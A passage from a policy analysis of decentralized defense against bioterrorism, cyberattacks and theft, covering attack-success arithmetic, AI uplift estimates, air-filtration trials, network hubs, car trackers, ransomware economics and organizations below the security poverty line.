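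Compartments are harder to build against disease. Border checks and quarantine can protect one country from another's failure, but only if officials detect the infection before travelers spread it. Filtered air makes each building safer whatever its neighbors do, though people move between buildings. Immunity can protect a whole population from imported cases if enough people have it. An engineered virus that spreads before it causes symptoms would get past quarantine most easily, so containing it would remain close to a weakest-link problem.

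### Which types need outside help

In *Why cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods in a similar way. Some depend on a single best effort, which one country or a small group can make alone. Some depend on the combined efforts of all countries, and others depend on the countries that contribute least.

Voluntary action can be enough to provide a best-shot good if someone cares a great deal about the result and can pay for it. For example, a government that wants a vaccine design can fund the most promising laboratories and let everyone use the design, without persuading other countries to join. The main risk is delay while each potential funder waits for another to act.

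Summation goods need more help, because the voluntary supply falls further behind as more people benefit. A government can subsidize the work, for example by paying people to test and repair common software, or it can use liability. Varian shows that the defender who can prevent failure most cheaply will make the socially best effort if it has to pay for the losses of others. For a flaw in a commercial program, that defender is usually the company that wrote it. The same rule would work badly for a volunteer maintainer, who could avoid the liability by giving up the project.

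For a weakest-link good, Varian finds that making defenders pay for every failure is not enough in general. Courts need a negligence rule, which sets a minimum standard of care and makes only those who fall short of it pay. For the clinic, school and bank in the example, the standard would be about 3 units each. A published standard also gives defenders a common target, which helps when each would act only if the others did.

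But a standard doesn't give anyone the means to meet it. Three units of effort would cost the clinic $30,000, as much as it could expect to gain from the system, and some organizations can't afford adequate security at all. Varian leaves differences in income out of his model. In a survey of military alliances that Varian cites, Todd Sandler and Keith Hartley often use NATO as an example, since its rich and poor members may carry quite different shares of the burden. If protection depends on the poorest member, money or technicians from a richer one may do more good than a rule that fines the poorest for weakness.

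Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem, because the disease could return from any country where it survived. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, writes that some countries lacked the capacity to eliminate it and needed others to help. The effort succeeded, but Barrett concludes that this was not inevitable. The money was hard to raise, even though the benefits to the world were more than 400 times the costs. *Smallpox and Global Governance*, citing his figures, reports that international donors provided $98 million, while the countries where smallpox was endemic spent $200 million. The United States, the largest donor, now recovers its contribution every 26 days in savings on vaccination and health care.

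The weakest members therefore needed a World Health Organization campaign to organize help for them, even though the return on that help was excellent. The campaign also had years to raise the money, and doctors had known the virus for centuries and already had a vaccine against it.

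## How reliable must defenses be when many people can attack?

Health workers fighting smallpox could fail in one country and try again the next year, but defenders who face an engineered virus may not get a second chance. How reliable their defenses must be therefore depends heavily on how many people attack.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that people make N attempts a year at a catastrophic attack, and that each attempt independently fails with probability r. The chance that all of them fail is r multiplied by itself N times, so the yearly chance of at least one success is

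1 − r^N.

To hold that chance at 1 percent, r must be at least 0.99^(1/N).

| Attempts a year | Reliability needed for a 1% yearly risk | Yearly risk if reliability stays at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 63% |

When the risk that at least one attack succeeds is small, it is close to N × (1 − r), where N is the number of attempts and r is the chance that defenses stop each one. Keeping that risk the same with ten times as many attempts therefore requires defenses that fail a tenth as often.

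Even if defenders meet the target of 1 percent risk per year, the catastrophe has about a 26 percent chance of happening within 30 years (1 − 0.99^30) and is nearly certain within a few centuries. If they instead halved the yearly risk every decade, starting from 1 percent, the chance that it ever happened would be about 18 percent.

The reliability r also counts attacks that fail because the attacker is incompetent. AI could remove much of that protection even if filters and police work as well as before.

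### People who could attack and people who would

The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applied similar reasoning to the survival of civilization. He let E be the number of people or groups able to end it and P the chance that each of them does so in a given year. Civilization then survives y years with probability

(1 − P)^(E × y),

and its median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years.

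To gauge how large E might become, Sotos counted the names on scientific papers about genetic techniques published over eight years. He found about 1.5 million, of which almost 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. He assumed that a future technique would give these researchers the means to end civilization. If 10,000 people had those means and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of using them in any year, the cumulative risk would reach 1 percent after about ten years and 50 percent after about 700.

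The model is deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes that every attack works and that the first one ends civilization. Better defenses lower E, because Sotos counts only people who could get past them. The model is useful mainly because it separates ability from intent. Many experts with no intent to attack add little risk, but P is close to 1 for anyone who has the skill and firmly intends to attack.

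*Dark Speculation* (2025) describes an argument by the AI risk analyst Holden Karnofsky that the people who know how to make a biological weapon and the people who want to use one barely overlap. AI could give the second group the skills of the first. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), the person who sent the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States had both the knowledge and highly sophisticated laboratory equipment. The letters killed five people and infected 17 others. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to use biological weapons but had limited expertise. After several failed attempts to make them, it turned to the nerve agent sarin. Hendrycks and colleagues count 13 people killed and more than 5,000 injured in its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway.

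In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated how many people could make a virus to start an epidemic, alone or in a very small group, and how many would try. He put the number with the skills and means at about 89,000, with a range from 23,000 to 405,000. He guessed that 0.3 per million would try each year among people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, and a tenth of that among people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. He also assumed that one release in five would start an epidemic. Together these estimates give a 0.15 percent yearly risk of an epidemic, which implies a competent attempt about once in 130 years.

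Righetti then supposed that AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning. In that scenario, the number of people able to attack rises to about 981,000 and the yearly risk to about 1 percent. The number of people grows elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newcomers are not trained biologists and Righetti thinks they are less inclined to try. The ranges for the yearly risk are very wide, from 0.02 to 1.4 percent without this coaching and from 0.15 to 13 percent with it.

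Righetti's figures imply that a person able to carry out an attack has about a one in 12 million chance of trying in a given year, which is close to the rate in Sotos's example. But Righetti's typical epidemic kills 2.5 million people, which is far from the end of civilization, though horrifying.

It is unclear how much AI has already increased the number of people able to attack. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had people without expertise write attack plans with or without an AI model, and experts scored the plans. They confirmed a material benefit only for radiological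 weapons. They also list a trial in which 153 novices did real laboratory work and AI made no significant difference to the main result. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

### What the record of attacks can show

Terrorists have rarely tried to use biological weapons. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) summarizes a University of Maryland database of 593 incidents between 1990 and 2024 in which non-state groups or individuals, mostly with ideological motives, pursued chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and only 28 of those involved a biological agent. Since 2011 every biological attack or attempt has used a toxin, which cannot spread from person to person. Incidents have generally become less frequent since about 2000.

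Few plots caused mass casualties. Using a related database, Gupta and colleagues report that 214 of 387 chemical plots led to the use of an agent and 11 caused at least 100 casualties. Of 89 biological plots, 23 led to the use of an agent and none caused that many casualties.

Zero out of 89 is encouraging, but 89 plots are too few to establish the reliability in the table. If each plot had a 3.3 percent chance of causing 100 casualties, there would have been a 5 percent chance of seeing none. By the same standard, it would take about 300 failures in a row to show that 99 percent of plots fail, and about 30,000 to show 99.99 percent. Nobody will ever have a record that long for engineered viruses, and nobody should want that many attempted attacks. Confidence in a very reliable defense therefore has to come from testing its parts and understanding how they could fail.

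Public records also miss plots that nobody discovered or that governments kept secret, so experts have to fill the gaps with judgment. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median of 46 experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI gained certain skills. Over 30 years, those rates would add up to total risks of about 9 and 36 percent. Forecasters differ even more about the risk of extinction. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the median biological risk expert gave engineered pathogens a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction, while the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predictions, gave 0.01 percent. If estimates of the number of attempts also differed by a factor of 100, we couldn't tell whether defenses needed to stop 99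 percent of them or 99.99 percent.

### Where the simple model goes wrong

The formula treats attempts as independent, but they come in waves. Binder finds surges of chemical and biological attacks by Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. Righetti suggests that news of a dangerous new virus might also inspire several attempts at once. Defenses designed for an average year could fail during a wave.

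Attacks can also succeed together. Suppose there are 100 attempts a year, each with a 1 percent chance of success. If they are independent, the chance of at least one success is 63 percent. Now suppose all the attempts rely on the same flaw, which has a 1 percent chance of existing in any year and lets them all succeed if it does. The average is still one success a year, but there is a 99 percent chance of none and a 1 percent chance of 100. If a single success would be catastrophic, the shared flaw makes a catastrophe less likely. If the targets are hospitals, the shared flaw is much worse than independent attacks, because 100 hospitals would need the same few repair teams on the same day.

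Layered defenses can also stop fewer attackers than expected, because those who get past one layer may be more likely to get past the others. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn 2025) collects arguments from both sides, including that attackers need only one success and that they must penetrate all defenses. Both can be true, because only one of many attempts has to succeed, but that attempt must get through every layer. Three layers that each stop 90 percent of attackers will together stop 99.9 percent if they fail independently, but only 90 percent if the same skilled tenth of attackers can get past every layer. Righetti makes a milder version of this point about biology. Someone capable enough to make a virus is probably also better than average at avoiding the police, so multiplying average failure rates underestimates the risk.

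The risk also depends on whether attackers keep trying after they fail. An intruder who can try 50 times against a 99 percent defense has a 39 percent chance of getting in, and a higher chance if they learn from each failure. Criminals who attack computers from a country that protects them can often keep trying. Making a virus is slower, and Righetti estimates that of the people who would spend a month on it, only about a third would continue for three months and 8 percent for a year. AI that shortened the work could therefore greatly increase the number of successes, even if nobody's intentions changed.

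Long preparation also gives police time to act. In studies Righetti cites, between 21 and 76 percent of lone attackers revealed something about their plans, depending on what the researchers counted. An arrest also keeps a person from attacking in later years, while plotters who merely give up may come back with another weapon. Binder reports that 12 of 32 abandoned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear plots led to a conventional plot. In 2017 an Islamic State cell in Sydney dropped a chemical plan, failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft and went back to chemicals before the authorities stopped it.

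Deterrence lowers N directly. If the threat of prison or the poor odds of success dissuaded nine out of ten plotters, the risk would fall as much as if defenses failed a tenth as often. Deterrence works least well on people who expect to die. Even if it only leads a plotter to use a bomb instead of a virus, society is probably better off, because a bomb cannot spread.

### When a 99 percent defense is good enough

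Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year to defraud a bank's customers, and each successful attempt costs $20,000. A defense that stops 99 percent of attempts lets 100 through and cuts the yearly loss from $200 million to $2 million. Most people would call this defense a success. The bank can repay its customers and study each case to improve its defenses.

If a defense that also stops 99 percent of attempts faces five attempts a year to release a virus that nobody could contain, the chance that at least one succeeds over 30 years is 1 − 0.99^150, or about 78 percent. A single success would be catastrophic, so defenders cannot learn case by case as the bank does.

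Weapons of the same type can pose different kinds of threat. Anthrax is a biological weapon, but it does not pass between people, so the amount released limits the harm. A contagious virus has no such limit because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, it copies itself. Most cyberattacks are limited in the harm they can do. Lohn notes that many people consider their effects so far small and reversible, but that cyberattacks could in principle cause disasters in almost any other field. An attack that left a whole country without power for months would be closer to a contagious virus than to these limited attacks.

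When harms are bounded, decentralized defenses can let some attacks through and still replace central control. If a single successful attack could be catastrophic, they would need a level of reliability that nobody can measure, unless something keeps the number of attempts very low or limits the damage a successful one can do.

### How resilience changes the calculation

Let c be the share of successful attacks that become catastrophes. The yearly chance of catastrophe is then

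1 − (1 − (1 − r) × c)^N.

If there are ten attempts a year, the defense stops 99 percent of them (r = 99 percent), and society has no resilience (c = 1), the annual risk is 9.6 percent. If society can contain nine out of ten successful attacks, the risk falls to 1 percent. Raising r to 99.9 percent would have the same effect, but containment may be easier.

Resilience would lower two numbers in Righetti's model. Ventilation, masks and quick isolation of the sick would reduce the one-in-five chance that a release causes an epidemic. Halving that chance would halve the overall risk of an epidemic, whether or not AI had made more people able to attack. Vaccines and hospital care would reduce the 2.5 million deaths if an epidemic did occur. If they cut deaths far enough, an attack that would have been a single-failure catastrophe would still be terrible, but the damage would be limited and people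 could learn from it.

Sotos doubts that defending against a biological attack will be easy. Unless people are already immune, someone has to detect the attack, identify the agent, and develop, test, manufacture and distribute a remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, before the disease takes hold. Each step depends on the one before it. He thinks a decentralized version, in which everyone holds the remedy and decides when to take it, would require more trust in the population than any government has shown. The always-on air filters that Buterin favors avoid both problems, though they would not stop every infection.

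### When more effort on both sides helps the attacker

So far r has been fixed, but attackers and defenders will both use AI to improve. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) found that in several kinds of conflict, growing investment by both sides first favors the attacker and later the defender, a pattern it calls offensive-then-defensive scaling.

One of their examples is the search for zero-days, software flaws that attackers know about and defenders don't. Suppose a program has V flaws, attackers find A of them and defenders find D, each at random. Defenders fix whatever they find. The expected number left for attackers to use is

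A × (V − D)/V.

If a system has 100 flaws and attackers and defenders search with equal effort, attackers have 9 usable flaws when each side finds 10. That number rises to 25 when each side finds 50, then falls to 9 when each finds 90 and to zero when each finds all 100. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both gives attackers more ways in. Later, defenders have found so many that few remain for attackers to use.

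Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern. First, a fully defended point must hold. Second, defenders must be able to defend every point fully if they spend enough. Third, attackers must be able to exploit the gaps until defenders reach that level. Fourth, the attack as a whole must succeed to some extent if it succeeds anywhere, and fail if it fails everywhere. Missile defense probably doesn't meet the second condition, because interceptors sometimes miss and too many of them get in one another's way. If each interceptor hits 90 percent of the time and both sides fire equal numbers, one of 10 missiles gets through, or ten of 100, so the attacker benefits when both sides spend more.

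AI that makes software flaws easier to find helps both attackers and defenders find more of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-term effect unclear, because both sides' AI tools may also tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders. In the long run, they expect defenders to gain if defenders can find a large majority of the flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

The model assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find. If both sides search equally hard but defenders fix only half of their discoveries or less, the number of usable flaws keeps rising until each side has found them all. In Anthropic's early count, volunteer maintainers had patched only about 14 percent of the flaws it reported. At that rate, attackers who found all 100 flaws in the example could still use 86. The share patched should rise as maintainers work through the reports, but better search helps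 defenders only to the extent that they repair what they find.

A head start can help defenders avoid the point at which attackers have the most usable flaws. If defenders have found and fixed 90 of 100 flaws by the time attackers have found 10, attackers can expect to have only one usable flaw, compared with 25 if each side had found 50 at the same pace. This is a good argument for giving defenders new models first.

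Even very thorough defenders may not be safe from an attacker who needs only one way in. If a system has 100 flaws and each side independently finds 99 of them, there is a 99 percent chance that the attackers have found the one the defenders missed. A bank can tolerate that risk, but a system whose failure would be catastrophic also needs a safeguard that still works after a break-in, such as a manual shutoff that no software controls.

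Biology fits the pattern less well. Defenders cannot prepare a separate vaccine for every possible virus. Sotos calculates that influenza A alone has about 880 million variants that differ in two letters of its genetic code. Most would behave no differently, but nobody could check them all. But a country has a finite number of buildings, and good ventilation works against any airborne virus, so defenders could come much closer to full coverage with clean air than with vaccines. Filters that only reduce infection would still leave some gaps, even if every building had them.

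## Do defenses protect people who do not adopt them?

When people choose their own protections, some will go without, but other people's defenses can still make them safer or less safe. A herd effect is the protection people without a defense gain when others adopt it. A vaccinated person who never catches measles can't pass it to an unvaccinated neighbor. Displacement is the shift of attacks from protected targets to unprotected ones. For example, a burglar who sees an alarm on one house may break into the house next door.

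Whether a defense protects people who do not adopt it depends mostly on how the threat reaches its victims. A virus spreads from person to person, so anyone who resists it can break a chain of infections. A burglar chooses his targets, so the effect of alarms on houses without them depends largely on whether he can tell which houses have them.

### How many people must take part to stop an outbreak

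The reproduction number R is the average number of people whom each infected person infects. Suppose that a share c of the population uses a defense that prevents a fraction e of the infections its users would otherwise catch. Each infected person then infects R(1 − ce) others. The outbreak dies out if this number is below 1, which requires

c > (1 − 1/R)/e.

If each infected person would otherwise infect three others (R = 3) and a vaccine prevents 90 percent of infections, about 74 percent of people must take it to stop the outbreak. This also largely protects the other 26 percent. But if the vaccine prevents less than 67 percent of infections, the outbreak continues even if everyone takes it.

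This formula can test Buterin's 2042 scenario, in which filtered air slows an outbreak and a protocol of masks and home isolation, followed by 60 percent of people, ends it. *d/acc* gives no figure for R, so suppose filters cut it to 2. If the protocol protected only the people who follow it, it would have to prevent more than 83 percent of their infections to end the outbreak, since (1 − 1/2)/0.6 is about 0.83.

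Masks and staying home also protect other people, which makes it easier to end an outbreak. Suppose that following the protocol reduces a person's chances of catching and of spreading the virus by the same fraction e, and that everyone follows it 60 percent of the time, at random. Each infected person then infects an average of 2(1 − 0.6e)² others instead of 2, and the outbreak ends if e is above about 49 percent.

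More likely, some people always comply and others never do. The virus then infects mostly people who ignore the protocol, and they spread it at the full rate. Each infected person infects 2(0.4 + 0.6(1 − e)²) others on average, so e must be above about 59 percent to bring this below one. That still seems achievable. For example, masks that halve the wearer's chance of infection would be just enough if masks and staying home together also cut spreading by two-thirds.

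However, the 40 percent who never comply can keep the outbreak going by themselves if R is above 2.5, because 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. Masks and tests used by the other 60 percent cannot prevent this, so the scenario works only if the filters have already brought R below 2.5.

All these figures assume that people have similar numbers of contacts and mix evenly, so someone who ignores the protocol is no more likely than anyone else to meet others who ignore it. If people who ignore it mostly live and work with one another, R stays close to 2 in that group and the outbreak continues among them.

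### How much cleaner air reduces infections

Air filters have a large potential herd effect because they protect everyone in a room, including visitors who don't know about them. Buterin guessed that better air might cut transmission by 75 percent, which would bring a virus with an R of 8 down to 2. Trials in real buildings have mostly found much smaller effects.

*High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (Hay, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 91 English care homes to receive portable filters or continue as usual. Staff placed the filters in shared rooms and in up to 16 bedrooms per home, and almost always kept them on. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which four Australian homes switched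 ultraviolet air cleaners on and off in different zones over two years. The cleaners kill germs as air passes through them, and the homes used them only in shared spaces.

Far-ultraviolet lamps can treat the whole room while people are in it. *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* explains that light at a wavelength of 222 nanometers kills many germs but barely penetrates living cells in the skin and eyes. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, compared one Danish care home that had lamps in its common rooms, another that also had them in residents' rooms, and ten homes that had none.

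| Trial | Defense | Change in infections | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hay and colleagues | Portable filters | 8% fewer | 36% fewer to 33% more |
| Shoubridge and colleagues | Ultraviolet air cleaners | 9% fewer | 23% fewer to 9% more |
| Kristensen and colleagues | Far-ultraviolet, common rooms | 88% fewer | 66% to 96% fewer |
| Kristensen and colleagues | Far-ultraviolet, common and residents' rooms | 31% fewer | 77% fewer to 107% more |

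The Danish trial counted only infections that hospitals treated, and its results are hard to believe. The home with fewer lamps had the best result, but it also cleaned its common rooms every day, while the home with more lamps cleaned them once a week. Kristensen and colleagues, one of whom works for the company that makes the lamps, did not assign homes at random. They call the results preliminary and suspect bias or chance.

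The English and Australian trials are better evidence. Neither found a statistically significant difference in its main comparison, although a later analysis of the Australian data found 12 percent fewer infections per week. Even the most favorable end of the English range, a 36 percent cut in infections, is less than half of Buterin's 75 percent. If transmission also fell by 36 percent, an R of 8 would drop only to about 5.

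Air cleaning might do better than this for several reasons. The English bedroom filters ran on their quietest setting. Carers who wash and feed residents can also infect them by touch or at close range, where a filter across the room does little. Carers and visitors also brought in infections from places without filters. If every building had filters, fewer of them would arrive infected, and a trial in scattered care homes can't measure that benefit. Hay and colleagues designed their trial to detect a halving of infections, so they could easily have missed a useful cut of 25 percent. But they doubt that homes would accept more filters or more powerful ones, because of the cost, noise and cold drafts.

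Blinded trials should give a clearer answer. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes a French trial with 848 devices in 12 nursing homes. Hidden filters block the ultraviolet light in some homes, so staff and residents cannot tell which devices work. The filters move to the other homes for the second winter, which ended in April 2026. A Canadian trial, *Far-UVC Light Devices in Long-term Care Facilities to Reduce Infections (UVCinLTCs)*, compares far-ultraviolet lamps with placebo lamps.

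Until there are better results, filtered air seems a reasonable way to slow an outbreak but not a reliable way to bring R down to 2. Without that reduction, 60 percent compliance would not be enough in Buterin's scenario.

### Why a few computers matter more than the rest

A computer worm copies itself from machine to machine, so protecting one machine can help protect others. But computers differ far more than people usually do in how many others they connect to, which can greatly raise the share of machines that must be protected before a worm can no longer spread widely.

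Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Immunization of complex networks*, modeled infections that spread along the links of a network. Let k be the number of links a machine has and λ the rate at which an infection crosses a link, compared with the rate at which machines recover. If people protect machines at random, the share they must protect is

1 − (1/λ) × (average of k)/(average of k²).

The formula squares the number of links because a machine with ten times as many links is more likely to catch the worm and can also pass it to ten times as many others. Suppose a network has 90 machines with 2 links each and ten hubs with 20 each, and λ is 0.5. By this formula, people who choose machines at random must protect about 83 percent of them to stop the worm. If the links were spread evenly, with 3.8 per machine, 47 percent would be enough. But in the same model, protecting just the ten hubs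 would also stop the worm.

In some networks, a few hubs have so many links that the average squared number of links per machine grows without limit as the network grows. Random protection then fails unless it covers every machine. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated two networks whose machines had six links on average. In the network with links spread fairly evenly, protecting about 39 percent of machines at random ended the infection. In the network with links spread very unevenly, random protection would have reliably ended the infection only if it covered every machine, but protecting the best-connected 16 percent was enough. They also used a map of part of the Internet, with 6,313 nodes. Protecting a quarter of the nodes at random cut the infection by less than half, while protecting a very small share of hubs eliminated it.

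This weakens the case for voluntary adoption if people's decisions to adopt have little to do with how connected they are. A campaign could persuade most computer owners to install a patch and still miss the hubs that matter most. Large cloud companies have good reasons to protect themselves, but a hub can also be a small supplier with access to thousands of clients' networks. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani concluded that only a global organization could secure the right routers and domains, though they did not know how it would operate.

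*Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) describes a more decentralized way to find hubs by picking members of a network at random, asking each to name one contact, and protecting that contact. If nine office computers connect only to one server, picking one of the ten machines at random finds the server one time in ten, while picking a machine at random and then one of its contacts finds it nine times in ten. Nobody needs a map of the whole network, but someone still has to run the survey and get the hubs to accept protection.

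Hubs matter less when a worm tries random Internet addresses instead of following links, so the simple threshold of 1 − 1/R is a better guide in that case.

### Hidden and advertised car trackers

Attackers who choose their targets respond to the defenses they can see. LoJack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car, so thieves cannot tell which cars have one. Police switch it on after a theft. They recovered 95 percent of stolen cars that had it, compared with about 60 percent of stolen cars overall.

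The economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied how LoJack car trackers affect other drivers in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998). They used data from 57 large American cities between 1981 and 1994 and accounted for local economic conditions, policing and the age of the population, according to *Lojack*, a set of lecture slides about the study. They found that every three trackers in a central city prevented about one theft a year. Thefts fell by 50 percent in Boston and 35 percent in Newark after LoJack arrived, according to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Crime was changing quickly in those years, so LoJack may not have caused all of these declines.

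The effect is surprisingly large given that only about 2 percent of cars had a tracker five years after LoJack entered a city. The slides suggest this is because a single tracked car can lead the police to a workshop that strips many stolen cars. If 3 percent of cars have trackers, a workshop that strips 50 stolen cars a year has a 78 percent chance of receiving at least one car with a tracker (1 − 0.97^50). In Los Angeles, LoJack helped police break up 53 such workshops.

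Thieves in Mexico knew which cars had trackers because Ford installed LoJack in all new cars of certain models in four states, starting in 2001, and its dealers advertised this widely. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) uses insurers' reports from 1999 to 2004 to compare thefts before and after the program began. Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48 percent, or about 119 a year. But thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year in states without the program, so thieves replaced about 18 percent of the thefts that the trackers prevented. The increase was greatest in the nearest states, where these models became about two and a half times as likely to be stolen.

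He found no clear shift to other models, probably because many thieves were supplying a market for particular parts. But his best guess is that another 42 thefts a year shifted to other models outside the program, which would raise displacement to 54 percent, though the true number of these thefts could well be zero. An earlier draft, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), found almost total displacement. The published study is more reliable, and it suggests that even advertised trackers prevented more thefts than they displaced.

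The Mexican program also deterred thieves when only some of its cars were covered. After the first year, owners had to pay for the recovery service, and only about 60 percent did. Thieves could not see who had paid, and second-year thefts of the program's cars were still 44 percent lower than they would have been without it.

Hidden protection does more for other people than advertised protection does, but owners have less reason to buy it, so people left to themselves will tend to buy too little of it. Ayres and Levitt estimated that the owner and insurer received less than a tenth of LoJack's total benefit, and too few drivers installed it as a result. Advertised protection is easier to sell because it keeps thieves away from the buyer's own car. It can also shift theft to unprotected cars, which gives a driver whose neighbors all have it more reason to buy it.

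### Ransomware when attackers no longer have to choose

Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files and demand payment to restore them. They can often scan a network and see whether it runs an outdated program, so a patch may send them to another target. Backups are usually hidden, so a gang doesn't know which victims will refuse to pay, and this makes attacks less profitable in general.

AI could change both effects. Suppose that a gang has time to attack 50 of 1,000 similar companies a year, so each company has a 5 percent chance of being a target. If 500 of them install visible defenses that always work, the gang still attacks 50 companies, but all of them are among the unprotected 500, whose risk doubles to 10 percent. But if AI agents let the gang attack every company, protecting 500 companies halves the number of victims. The other 500 are no worse off, because the gang would have attacked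 them anyway.

Automation therefore makes visible defenses more useful to society, because they no longer just divert attackers to other companies. But it leaves companies without such defenses much worse off, because they can no longer hope that a gang will be too busy to attack them.

AI also weakens the protection that hidden backups give to others. Suppose that each attack costs a ransomware gang $5,000 in labor and that one victim in ten pays $100,000, so the average attack brings in $10,000. If more companies keep backups and only 4 percent of victims pay, the average falls to $4,000 and the gang has no reason to continue, which protects even companies without backups. But if AI cuts the cost of an attack to $500, the gang profits as long as more than one victim in 200 pays.

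These examples are extreme. A gang may need people to negotiate with victims and launder the money, so it would probably still prefer rich targets. Some attackers also won't switch targets, whatever defenses they meet. A spy who wants one company's designs gains little from breaking into another company, and a thief with an order for Ford parts gains little from stealing a Toyota.

### When one company's neglect discourages another

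Defenses can also affect other people's willingness to protect themselves. In 2003, the economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal modeled one such case, which they called interdependent security. Their main example was an airline that screens its own passengers' bags but does not recheck bags transferred from other airlines, so its screening cannot stop a bomb that another airline missed.

The same problem arises for two companies with connected networks. Let p be the chance that an attacker breaks into an unprotected company directly, q the chance that an attacker reaches it through an unprotected partner, and L the loss from a break-in. Security stops direct attacks but not those that come through the partner. If the partner is secure, investing in security saves a company pL on average. If the partner is not, it saves only

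p(1 − q)L,

because some of the time the company would have suffered the loss anyway.

Suppose that L is $1 million, p is 20 percent, q is 30 percent and security costs $170,000. Investing in security reduces a company's expected loss by $200,000 if its partner also invests, but by only $140,000 if the partner does not. Each company will therefore invest only if it expects the other to do so. Each spends $170,000 if both invest and expects to lose $440,000 if neither does, but neither company gains by investing alone.

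Vaccination creates the opposite incentive, because a vaccine also protects against infections caught from other people. As more people get vaccinated, the risk to everyone else falls, and so does their reason to get vaccinated. Voluntary vaccination may therefore stall just short of the herd immunity threshold, whereas investment in connected networks tends to either spread or collapse.

Kunreuther and Heal use the term "tipping" for the moment when investment in security starts to spread. Suppose four companies all connect to one another, and each unprotected partner has a 10 percent chance of letting an attacker through. If none has security, a company that invests saves p(1 − q)³L, or about $146,000, which is less than the $170,000 cost. If an insurer or a large customer persuades two of the companies to invest, each of the others has only one unprotected partner left. Investing now saves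 each of them $180,000, so both invest without help. Once all four are secure, each saves $200,000 by staying secure, so the insurer can stop paying.

A temporary subsidy to a few well-chosen companies can therefore replace a permanent rule for everyone. But someone has to know which companies to start with, and the subsidy only spreads security to companies that find it worth buying once their partners have it. If security costs a small clinic $250,000, the clinic won't invest even when all its partners do, and attackers can still use it to get into their networks.

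## What happens to organizations that cannot afford security?

A clinic that can't afford security is below the "security poverty line," even if all its partners have security. Wendy Nather, who had run security for public and private organizations, coined the term in 2011. Cisco's *Breaking the cycle of security poverty* (2023) quotes her definition of it as "the line below which an organization cannot be effectively protected." Decentralized defense relies on organizations to protect themselves, so it matters how many are below this line and whether anyone can lift them above it.

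### Money, expertise, capability and influence

Nather says these organizations lack money, expertise, capability and influence. Money pays for tools and staff, and expertise means having people who know which tools to buy and how to run them. Capability is the ability to make changes. For example, a business that doesn't run its own network can't add protections to it. Influence is the power to make suppliers and partners improve their security. A large bank can threaten to leave a careless software supplier, but the supplier may hardly notice if one school leaves.

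More money, expertise, or capability often does little without the others. Levy points out in *The Cybersecurity Poverty Line* that an organization with money but no expertise buys tools it doesn't use, and that experts can't install what they recommend if the organization lacks capability.

Large organizations can be below the line too. In *Buying down risk*, Herr, Morgus and colleagues (2022) cite a 2019 US Senate report that found severe underinvestment in security at eight federal agencies. They also note that public bodies try to save taxpayers' money by using equipment until it fails, which conflicts with the usual advice to update it constantly. When a town or small firm trains a good security specialist, a larger company often hires that person away.

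The figures they collected are old but suggest a widespread problem. In a 2019 British survey, 36 percent of small and medium-sized firms considered themselves below the line. In 2017, the health company Kaiser Permanente estimated that up to 75 percent of the healthcare industry was below it. Levy writes that fewer than 35,000 of the world's 359 million businesses employ a chief information security officer. That comparison exaggerates the problem, since a corner shop doesn't need one. Levy's company, Sophos, sells security to firms without such an officer.

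Weak security can be expensive for the public and for other companies. A 2019 ransomware attack cost the city of Baltimore more than $18 million. Intruders broke into a small heating and air-conditioning contractor and used its access to the retailer Target to steal millions of customers' card details from the cash registers.

### Why an AI model is not enough

An AI model can supply some of the missing expertise. Levy expects AI agents to sort through security alerts within seconds for a manufacturer that has no security team. But he warns that well-run organizations will make better use of AI and pull further ahead.

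About 70 percent of websites run on PHP, a programming language. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several PHP bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, the security company Calif used AI to help turn such bugs into working attacks, and warned the foundation that maintains PHP. The project released emergency fixes on October 21, and website owners largely escaped a wave of mass break-ins.

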